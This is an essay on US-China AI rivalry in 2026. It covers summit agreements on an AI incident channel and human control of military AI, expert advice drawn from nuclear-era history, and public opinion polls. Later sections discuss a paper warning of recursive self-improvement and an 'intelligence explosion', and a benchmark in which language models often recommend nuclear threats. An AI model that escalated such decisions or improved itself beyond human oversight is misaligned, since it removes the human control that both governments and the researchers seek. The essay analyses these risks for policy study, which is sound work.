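The Chinese government's plans mostly concern the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It sets no numerical targets for how capable the models should be. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should take advantage of open-source AI and offered to help developing nations, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Eric Schmidt, whose commission had warned Washington about Chinese AI, wrote with Selina Xu in The New York Times in 2025 that China was less concerned with reaching AGI than with using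 the technology it already had.

Spending seems to support Schmidt's view, but it is hard to interpret. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion in one year. Chinese companies may have spent less because they could not buy the best chips.

Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in large numbers, but Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

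Chinese labs want more computing power, since they rent it abroad. The most likely explanation is that Beijing discouraged the purchases to protect its own chipmakers, which Bessent thinks are many years behind. China's leaders would have little reason to accept a delay in getting computing power if they expected superintelligence within two or three years, which suggests that they expect a long competition.

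Chinese labs also publish the weights of many of their leading models, and Xi has encouraged openness. A government that expected those models to decide a military contest would probably keep them secret. If Beijing began keeping its best models secret, or concentrating scarce chips in one lab, that would suggest its view had changed.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the leadership mainly wants AI used across the economy, while allowing several labs to pursue AGI. A secret programme could also exist, but it would need large numbers of chips, which are hard to hide from the companies that are short of them.

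### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Days later China's foreign ministry said the two governments would also hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought Beijing was trying to buy time and forestall new American tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026).

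The first session under Trump took place shortly before the September summit, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

After the September summit each government published a text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two texts differ only slightly. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that China had agreed to use it too. The Chinese text kept "AI", and the foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

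A larger problem is what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Two months later the scope was still unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the governments as having agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker than the promise to establish one.

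Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, then had an unplanned lunch. Bessent had hoped for more from the meeting. On 10 November he had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control, but the passage does not mention the military. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

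Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be and gave no date, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Both governments |
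| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it | Both governments, without defining an incident |
| Military decisions | Humans must stay involved | AI must remain under human control | Only China's general wording |
| Joint guardrails | The two leaders will set some | More cooperation on AI | No agreed text |

Bessent's description contains two different promises. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target or a ship's defences fire at an incoming missile, while the second might let AI do either alone. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments would have to decide what counts as major and how much human participation is enough.

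A human could also be involved only in name. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an opponent. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

In an earlier agreement that was narrower but firmer, Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the sentence, and the Chinese government's summary echoed it. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted the declaration from the Xinhua news agency.

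### What two leaders can and cannot stop

Trump and Xi set up the dialogue and agreed to the incident channel within about five months, without asking a legislature. On 19 November Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but a day later he announced the joint guardrails. He didn't need anyone in Washington to approve this change of position, and he wouldn't need approval to reverse it.

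Their meeting did not stop the escalation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the rule on rented computing power took effect as planned, and that Bessent and Rubio, whose departments helped draft it, sat beside Trump at the talks. China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier but did not mention the rule in its readout. Trump had loosened earlier controls and could have suspended this one, so it went ahead through his choice as well as his advisers' pressure.

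Beijing appears to see Trump as a restraint on his own government. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials blame the latest controls on divisions inside the administration and therefore want to protect their relationship with the president. China's response to a dispute a few days after the summit fits this. When the US communications regulator restricted Chinese telecoms companies, China's commerce ministry said the decision contradicted the consensus between the two leaders but avoided criticising Trump, according to *Тръмп и Си затоплиха отношенията, но нов спор разтърси Вашингтон и Пекин* in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart.

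Xi faces less open opposition than Trump and could probably slow Chinese labs with an order. Trump would need Congress to set a binding limit at home, so he could not easily offer one in return. There is no public sign that Xi has offered to slow Chinese labs or that Trump has asked him to. None of the points they agreed on limits how fast a lab in either country may train a model.

These two leaders were probably not necessary for what they did agree, either. The Geneva talks and the Lima statement came under Biden, so another American president might well have continued them. China confirmed the new dialogue in May, before the Hugging Face attack in July, so the attack did not start it. But the attack may have made an incident channel look more useful by giving both governments a recent example of what they might have to report.

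Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without a president. Trump, who has two years left in office, emphasized the leaders themselves when he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The two were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

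Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, five weeks before they initialled the test ban. Unlike the hotline, the test ban limited weapons, and it needed a written text, a way for each side to detect cheating and a vote in the Senate.

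## When leaders defer to experts

Neither Trump nor Xi can judge for himself whether an AI model is close to building its own successor. Xi gave his 2025 instructions on AI after a scientist lectured the Politburo, and American officials rely on agencies, think tanks and the labs themselves. Deferring to experts means accepting their judgement without being able to check it. Most people do this with doctors, and it usually works because patients can compare surgeons' track records, but a president has no such record for experts who predict when superintelligence will arrive.

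### Why leaders cannot check the claims

The labs hold the best evidence about frontier AI, since they test their models for months before the public sees them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that AI research has gone from very open to much more secretive within several years. Officials can read published test scores, but they rarely see failed runs or results that a lab chose not to publish.

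Secrecy also adds to an expert's authority. According to the essay *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons*, citizens turned to nuclear experts partly because the experts seemed to have esoteric knowledge, including secret information. Someone who can tell a minister about an unreleased model has the same advantage.

The people who know most about AI often gain if leaders believe a particular answer. A lab employee with shares in the company benefits if the government thinks AI will decide the contest with China and helps build data centres. A safety researcher may gain funding and standing if the government thinks AI is dangerous. Neither is necessarily wrong or dishonest, but a leader who can't check their claims can't easily correct for their interests.

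A finding can pass through a company, researchers, a journalist and an adviser before it reaches a leader. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The company decided what to measure and whether to publish it. Researchers including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then cited the figure in a paper on automated AI research. The summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that such automation "could" compress years of progress into months. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first reported the researchers as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but added further down that they considered it far from certain. An adviser condensing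 the article into a one-page briefing might keep only the first statement.

Selection starts even earlier, with who becomes an expert. People who think AI will never matter much rarely build careers at frontier labs, and leaders tend to appoint advisers whose general outlook they share.

Experts may also give political advice with the authority of technical advice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* argued that scientists are as passionate about politics as other people, so their political counsel needs examining "in the cold light of logic". A physicist knows better than a president whether a bomb would work, but the decision to build it depends partly on what a rival government will do, and the physicist may know no more about that than anyone else.

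### The Einstein-Szilard letter

In July 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard visited Albert Einstein and explained how uranium might sustain a nuclear chain reaction, a possibility Einstein had not considered. On 2 August Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt could not check the physics, so he had to rely on Einstein's fame instead of evidence, and Einstein had relied on Szilard for the central idea.

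Roosevelt set up a committee with a first research budget of $6,000. The work moved slowly until 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and Vannevar Bush took their findings to the president. The letter proposed the step but probably did not drive the full programme, because Roosevelt would have received the British findings without it.

The fear behind the letter was mistaken. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. His armaments minister and the German physicists had expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The American programme cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in 1944 and gave Soviet spies secrets to steal, which hastened the Soviet bomb. According to the article, American scientists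 were still right to urge the effort in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany's.

Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life, though he thought the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification.

The same scientists had much less success when they argued for restraint. Niels Bohr, the century's most famous physicist after Einstein according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), foresaw a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union and took his concerns to Roosevelt in August 1944. The next month Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his proposal to tell Moscow about the bomb and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing. In March 1945 Einstein signed another letter, asking Roosevelt to hear Szilard's concerns, but the president died before reading it. That July, Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned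 Truman to set limits on the bomb's use, but the petition probably never reached him.

One reason for the difference is that by 1945 the government had its own large staff of nuclear experts and needed these scientists less. But the advice had changed too. Leaders had accepted warnings they could not check when these supported building a bomb, but they trusted the scientists less when the scientists wanted limits.

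### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In August 1961, General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, believed that the Soviet Union had about 1,000 ICBMs, according to *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who was a RAND analyst at the time.

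It had four, all at one site. The United States had about forty.

Ellsberg attributed the figure of four to the National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961, the agencies' joint judgement. The declassified text gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers; the June range was 50 to 100. New satellite photographs had persuaded most of the agencies, but the intelligence chief of the Air Force, the agency whose budget depended most on the threat, dissented and put the number at about 50.

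The Army and Navy had doubted the gap earlier. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, their dissent was sidelined and the government kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. Both services competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in a low estimate, just as the Air Force had an interest in a high one. A president can learn by comparing experts whose interests conflict, if they all reach him. Dwight Eisenhower, a former general who had seen secret photographs from spy planes, doubted the gap and resisted demands for a crash programme.

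The mistaken estimates made the American build-up more urgent and help to explain its timing, but its final size owed more to politics. Kennedy's government went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it knew by then that the gap favoured the United States. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, later said that Congress would not have accepted fewer.

### York and Zuckerman's charge against the scientists

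Herbert York ran the Livermore weapons laboratory and then directed research at the Pentagon. In the preface to his book *The Advisors*, he wrote that American policies had driven the technological arms race substantially faster than the country's security required (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *The Advisors*, 2011). He attributed this to wealth and dynamic science, which gave the United States more ideas for weapons than its rival had.

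Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser until 1971, blamed the laboratories more directly, writing in *Britain and the bomb* that defence scientists "are not apostles of peace" (Zuckerman, 1981). In his account, a scientist rather than a soldier usually first suggests a new or improved warhead, arguing that the other side could build it too. Military officers adopt the idea as a requirement, and ministers who cannot assess it approve the money. When the rival responds with its own version, the warning seems to have been correct.

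One objection is that politicians choose which experts to hear. Zuckerman partly concedes this in the same passage, where he tells leaders to stop sheltering behind experts who take the harder line. He goes further in *Star Wars in a nuclear world*, remarking that Ronald Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, known as Star Wars, would have attracted little attention had anyone but the president proposed it. In *Science, technology and the arms race*, Panofsky (1981), a physicist who advised several American governments, argued that the whole build-up continued because both superpowers used nuclear weapons mainly as political tools.

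Governments also worked against experts who gave unwelcome advice. The dissertation *Containing science* describes how the US government tried to counter the arguments of scientists who favoured disarmament, some of whom, like the physicist Hans Bethe, worked within the government. The Atomic Energy Commission showed other advisers that they might be punished for dissent when it withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

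Scientists sometimes slowed the nuclear arms race. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* credits elite physicists with a campaign for arms control that culminated in the 1963 test ban. The historian Benjamin Wilson is more critical. He told the Harvard Gazette that such advisers "wore a progressive face" but ended up protecting the existing system, and so closed off more radical change (*Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, 2025).

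York and Zuckerman explain well why so many weapons proposals appeared and why the people making them seemed so persuasive, but they explain less well why governments adopted some and rejected others. The 1963 test ban treaty succeeded after Eisenhower and Kennedy had both wanted a ban, while Bohr failed with leaders who did not want to share the secret of the atomic bomb.

### Expert advice to race in AI

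Expert advice from Eric Schmidt's national security commission brought the race with China into official AI policy. The commission's fifteen members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They understood the technology far better than most legislators, and their companies sold the computing services that a larger government programme would need. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

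Schmidt later opposed one form of racing, an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, he, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued against such a project because China might respond with sabotage. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe it as a regime in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. An official could therefore cite Schmidt to support a bigger national effort or to oppose the most ambitious version of one.

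Leopold Aschenbrenner reached policymakers in Washington from outside government. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and two months later he published "Situational Awareness", an essay series of about 165 pages. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the government would eventually run the AGI effort itself. He also wanted much better security at the labs, and thought a comfortable lead would give America time to make superintelligence safe.

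He then started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. The fund does well if AI grows as he predicted, so he now has a financial interest in the advice he gives, though he may simply have invested in what he already believed. In November 2024 the congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan-style programme much like the one he expected. The timing suggests that he influenced the recommendation but does not prove it, since Schmidt's commission and others had made related arguments for years.

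Lab leaders also advise governments directly. In April 2024 the Biden administration appointed Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Huang to a board on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. They had knowledge the officials needed, but the officials had few ways to check what they said. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend requiring labs to disclose more, even if only to officials, and having government offices with technical staff who could understand the disclosures. Britain and the United States have set up institutes of this kind, but they depend largely on access that the labs grant voluntarily.

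Some outside advisers are more cautious about committing to one course. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 473* that RAND advised Washington in 2026 to keep its options open because nobody knew how the next phase of AI would go. RAND recommended that the government invest in AI safety, better information about computing power at home and abroad, and technology to verify possible agreements. But it also wanted to secure America's geopolitical advantage, so it was not arguing for giving up the lead.

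By September 2026, leaders no longer needed much technical support to argue for racing. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Scott Bessent argued that "we can't pause" because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Bessent is an investor by profession, not an AI specialist. His claim combines a technical judgement about how much a lead is worth with a political judgement about what Beijing would do, and experts dispute both.

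### Experts as a brake

Twenty days later, leading researchers published the most prominent expert case for preparing to slow down. The paper had 22 authors, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the basis for modern AI. Horvitz, who had served on Schmidt's commission, also signed.

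Their central concern is that recursive self-improvement could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up development of the next. Frontier labs employ a few thousand researchers, but the authors estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. If nothing held the process back, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. They cite projections suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

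The authors also say what might prevent this: data and computing power are limited, returns to further research may diminish, and training a large model takes three months or more. They say the explosion has not begun. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* notes that they describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and partly indirect, and that Anthropic's observations of its own work do not independently validate their hypotheses.

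They ask governments to place auditors inside some of the companies and to require reports on how much research AI already does. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, international agreements on pace, and tools to verify compliance. They warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

The signatories' interests are mixed, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. Pachocki and Clark help lead companies that are trying to automate AI research, and the limits they propose would restrict those companies. But a warning that AI could soon transform the world may also attract investors. The authors signed in a personal capacity, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

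Hinton has also briefed Congress. Trump, who had already dismissed such warnings as a hoax, told the United Nations in September that his country would completely reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. These scientists are at least as eminent in their field as Einstein was in physics. Officials listened to them because of their standing, but they did not get the decision they wanted because the president had already made up his mind and other advisers supported him.

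Trump could also have found respectable doubters. On 27 September, the day before the paper appeared, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) set out a sceptical view of the same idea. Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who was early to predict the fall in the cost of solar power. When experts disagree, a leader has to choose between them on other grounds, such as ideology or trust in the person speaking. The race can continue without agreement among experts, but a politician who wants to slow it has to explain why the doubters are wrong.

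### When the warning comes from a rival

Labs also have to decide whether to believe one another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab gains if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

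Some invented numbers show how much this suspicion matters. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Its rival's warning system detects 90 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of safe cases. If the lab trusts its rival to report honestly, a warning raises its estimate to 69 percent. If it suspects that the rival would also report a danger half the time when its system found nothing, the warning raises the estimate to only 30 percent, so a lab that would stop at 50 percent would carry on even if the warning were true.

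The model's "hysteresis trap" arises from the fear of losing position. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as its present conditions, as when iron stays magnetic after the magnetising current stops. In the trap, labs that are already racing require too high a level of risk before they act. For example, two labs might each start the safety project at an estimated risk of 30 percent if the other did the same, but wait for 80 percent if acting alone. If evidence then puts the risk at 60 percent, both keep racing, although both would prefer to act together.

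Selective disclosure makes the problem worse. A lab that sincerely wants its rival to stop may publish its most alarming test results and withhold the reassuring ones. The rival knows the lab has this incentive, so it cannot tell whether the results are typical. It then has reason to discount the next warning too, even if that warning leaves nothing out. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival comes close to verifying the evidence for itself.

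A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Evaluators inside the labs may be the nearest substitute, but only if they have enough access and rivals trust them.

Even an accident that nobody can dispute may not slow the race for long. A mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster will have little effect unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for damage. The events of 2026 fit this prediction only partly, since the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop some of its training, but it resumed within weeks.

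### AI systems as advisers

Governments have begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, in defence and diplomacy. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but models can still influence the analysis and options those humans receive. An official who relies on a model has trouble judging its advice, as with a human expert's, and even the model's developers cannot fully explain its answers.

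*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested how eight models respond to nuclear questions, using 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Half the scenarios dealt with escalation in a crisis, and the rest with arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US military.

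Each scenario offered a fixed set of answers. In a crisis, these were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Every model answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

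The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of their answers about crises, but they recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference. Across all models, the rate was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised DeepSeek's rate by up to 8 percentage points but had no significant effect on most models.

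Restraint in one area did not carry over to another. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 percent of its answers. The models also frequently disagreed with themselves:

| Model | Crisis prompts with the same answer all five times | Crisis prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
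| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these, so the results cannot show whether models are more aggressive than officials. Another study from August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, did compare models with people, using a simplified AI race game. In each round, a company could advance one step safely at a cost, or one and a half steps unsafely while building up the risk of a setback. According to the study's title and subtitle, people were more diverse than the models, which showed "extreme policies".

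The nuclear benchmark does not measure what a leader would do with such advice. A president can ask further questions, consult allies, reject every option or ignore the model, and bears the consequences. The benchmark's fixed answers also leave out bargains. In a small follow-up test, the researchers let the models reject all the listed options. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. Truman never heard a developed proposal of that kind before he decided on the hydrogen bomb.

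The tested models were older versions and lacked the documents, tools and instructions that a defence ministry would add. These additions could change the answers. Nobody has measured how far leaders would defer to the models. An official who already wanted a nuclear threat on the list of options could ask DeepSeek the same question several times and pass on the answer that suited him.

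## Which way public pressure pushes

Public pressure is the influence of voters, media and organised campaigns on decision-makers. Elected leaders cannot choose their voters the way they can choose advisers who agree with them. Elections apply this pressure slowly, since Americans vote for Congress every two years and rarely on AI alone. News coverage works faster. For example, Truman pressed for an early report on the hydrogen bomb because journalists had begun to write about it.

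Campaigns keep public attention on an issue between elections, but they cannot force anyone to act. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published a letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab announced a pause. The employees who signed the 2026 letter had more leverage because the labs could not easily replace them.

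Residents who oppose a data centre often have more direct power, because a city council can refuse permission for the building, even though it cannot tell OpenAI how to test a model.

### What it costs a leader to back down

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer politically at home, a penalty known as an audience cost. This makes a threat more believable, because the leader has something to lose by not carrying it out, but also harder to withdraw. A president who has promised voters that the country will win the AI race might keep racing partly to avoid looking weak.

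Michael Tomz tested the idea in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) by asking Americans about an imaginary invasion. Disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher when he threatened to intervene and then did nothing than when he stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and were more sceptical. They found that leaders usually avoid clear commitments and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz showed in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that presidents can reduce this disapproval by saying that new information changed their minds.

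Trump's position in 2026 fits the sceptics better. He wrote in September that whoever wins AI wins, then announced "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping in November. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, 77 percent of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and another 42 percent weren't sure. Few of his own voters seemed committed enough to his AI policy to punish him for changing it.

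Another objection is that the public may only be repeating what leaders told it. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have few settled views on distant issues and take their cues from politicians and commentators they trust. So a leader who says that voters demand a race may have created that demand.

### The naval scare of 1909

Britain's Liberal government wanted to limit naval spending, partly to pay for old-age pensions. The Admiralty asked for six new dreadnoughts, the type of battleship that had made older ones obsolete, because it believed Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme stated. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, both then in the cabinet, would accept only four. In February 1909 ministers agreed to build four at once and another four if German building made them necessary.

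The opposition Conservatives demanded all eight immediately. One of their MPs, George Wyndham, supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Conservative newspapers took it up. In July the government announced that it would build the other four, citing Austrian and Italian plans. By Churchill's later account, the Admiralty had demanded six and the economists had offered four, so the government ended up building more than either had proposed.

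Several people who encouraged the alarm stood to gain from it. H. H. Mulliner ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, an arms company short of naval orders, and had warned the government since 1906 that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, passed information to J. L. Garvin, the editor of *The Observer*. The Conservatives had an interest in making the government look weak.

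The alarm had some basis, since Germany had placed some orders early. But ministers told Parliament that Germany might have as many as 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and it had only nine by then.

The public anger was probably real, but voters could not count German battleships themselves and relied for information on people with something to gain. By the time of the outcry, the cabinet had already provided for eight ships, and public pressure helped turn its conditional promise of the last four into a firm one. Without that pressure, Britain would still have built the first four and perhaps, given the Admiralty's request, two more.

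### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket mattered more than the satellite, because a similar rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower said five days later that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

Politicians and journalists were quicker than the public to treat the launch of Sputnik as a national emergency. The political commentator Samuel Lubell, who interviewed voters at the time, found no evidence of panic or hysteria. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski also argues in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) that the panic described in most accounts has been exaggerated.

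Some saw Sputnik as an opportunity. On 17 October 1957, George Reedy, an aide to the Senate's Democratic leader, Lyndon Johnson, advised him that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. Johnson opened hearings in November. The armed services wanted money for their own rockets, and supporters of federal aid to education had been preparing proposals before the launch.

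Within a year of Sputnik, the government had created a military research agency (now DARPA) and NASA, and Congress had passed a large education programme. The United States would have launched a satellite anyway, since it had announced in 1955 that it planned to. Without Sputnik, NASA and the education money would probably have come later, and perhaps on a smaller scale. Sputnik also made it easier to believe in the missile gap.

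The pressure on Eisenhower therefore came mostly from Congress, the press and the armed services, which claimed to speak for the public. Politicians have since reused the Sputnik comparison. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Liu and Widder found less interest in national rivalry among technology enthusiasts. American officials discussed the chips behind the model as a leak in export controls, while Reddit users focused on Nvidia's share price. These users had clearly not adopted the officials' account, though people who write about chips online are hardly typical voters.

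### What Americans say about speed and China

Voters have not demanded a faster AI race. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Even among Republicans, 54 percent chose "too quickly", although the Republican president was saying the opposite.

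That result is hard to explain if voters simply follow their party's leader. The public also favored a slowdown before the lab leaders did. In July 2023 YouGov polled American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, and 72 percent wanted to slow AI down while 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Amodei may have influenced the newer result, since he had called for a slowdown less than two weeks before that polling began.

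Different questions produce very different margins. A poll for Politico found Americans much more divided over a pause, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The pollster, Public First, is a London-based company, not the American political group of the same name.

| Pollster | When and who | Question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Spring 2025, over 3,000 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? (shortened) | 80% rules, 9% speed | Gallup |
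| Public First (London) | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? (paraphrased) | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Blaze |
| Not named | 15–16 September 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation | *Trump and AI* |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? (paraphrased) | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |

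The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, sponsored the Gallup poll. The sponsor had no obvious interest in finding support for slower development, which makes the 80 percent figure more persuasive. But the word "safety" appeals to almost everyone. When AP-NORC asked about each aim separately, about half of Americans also considered promoting innovation highly important, so the 76 to 12 result partly reflects respondents having to choose between aims.

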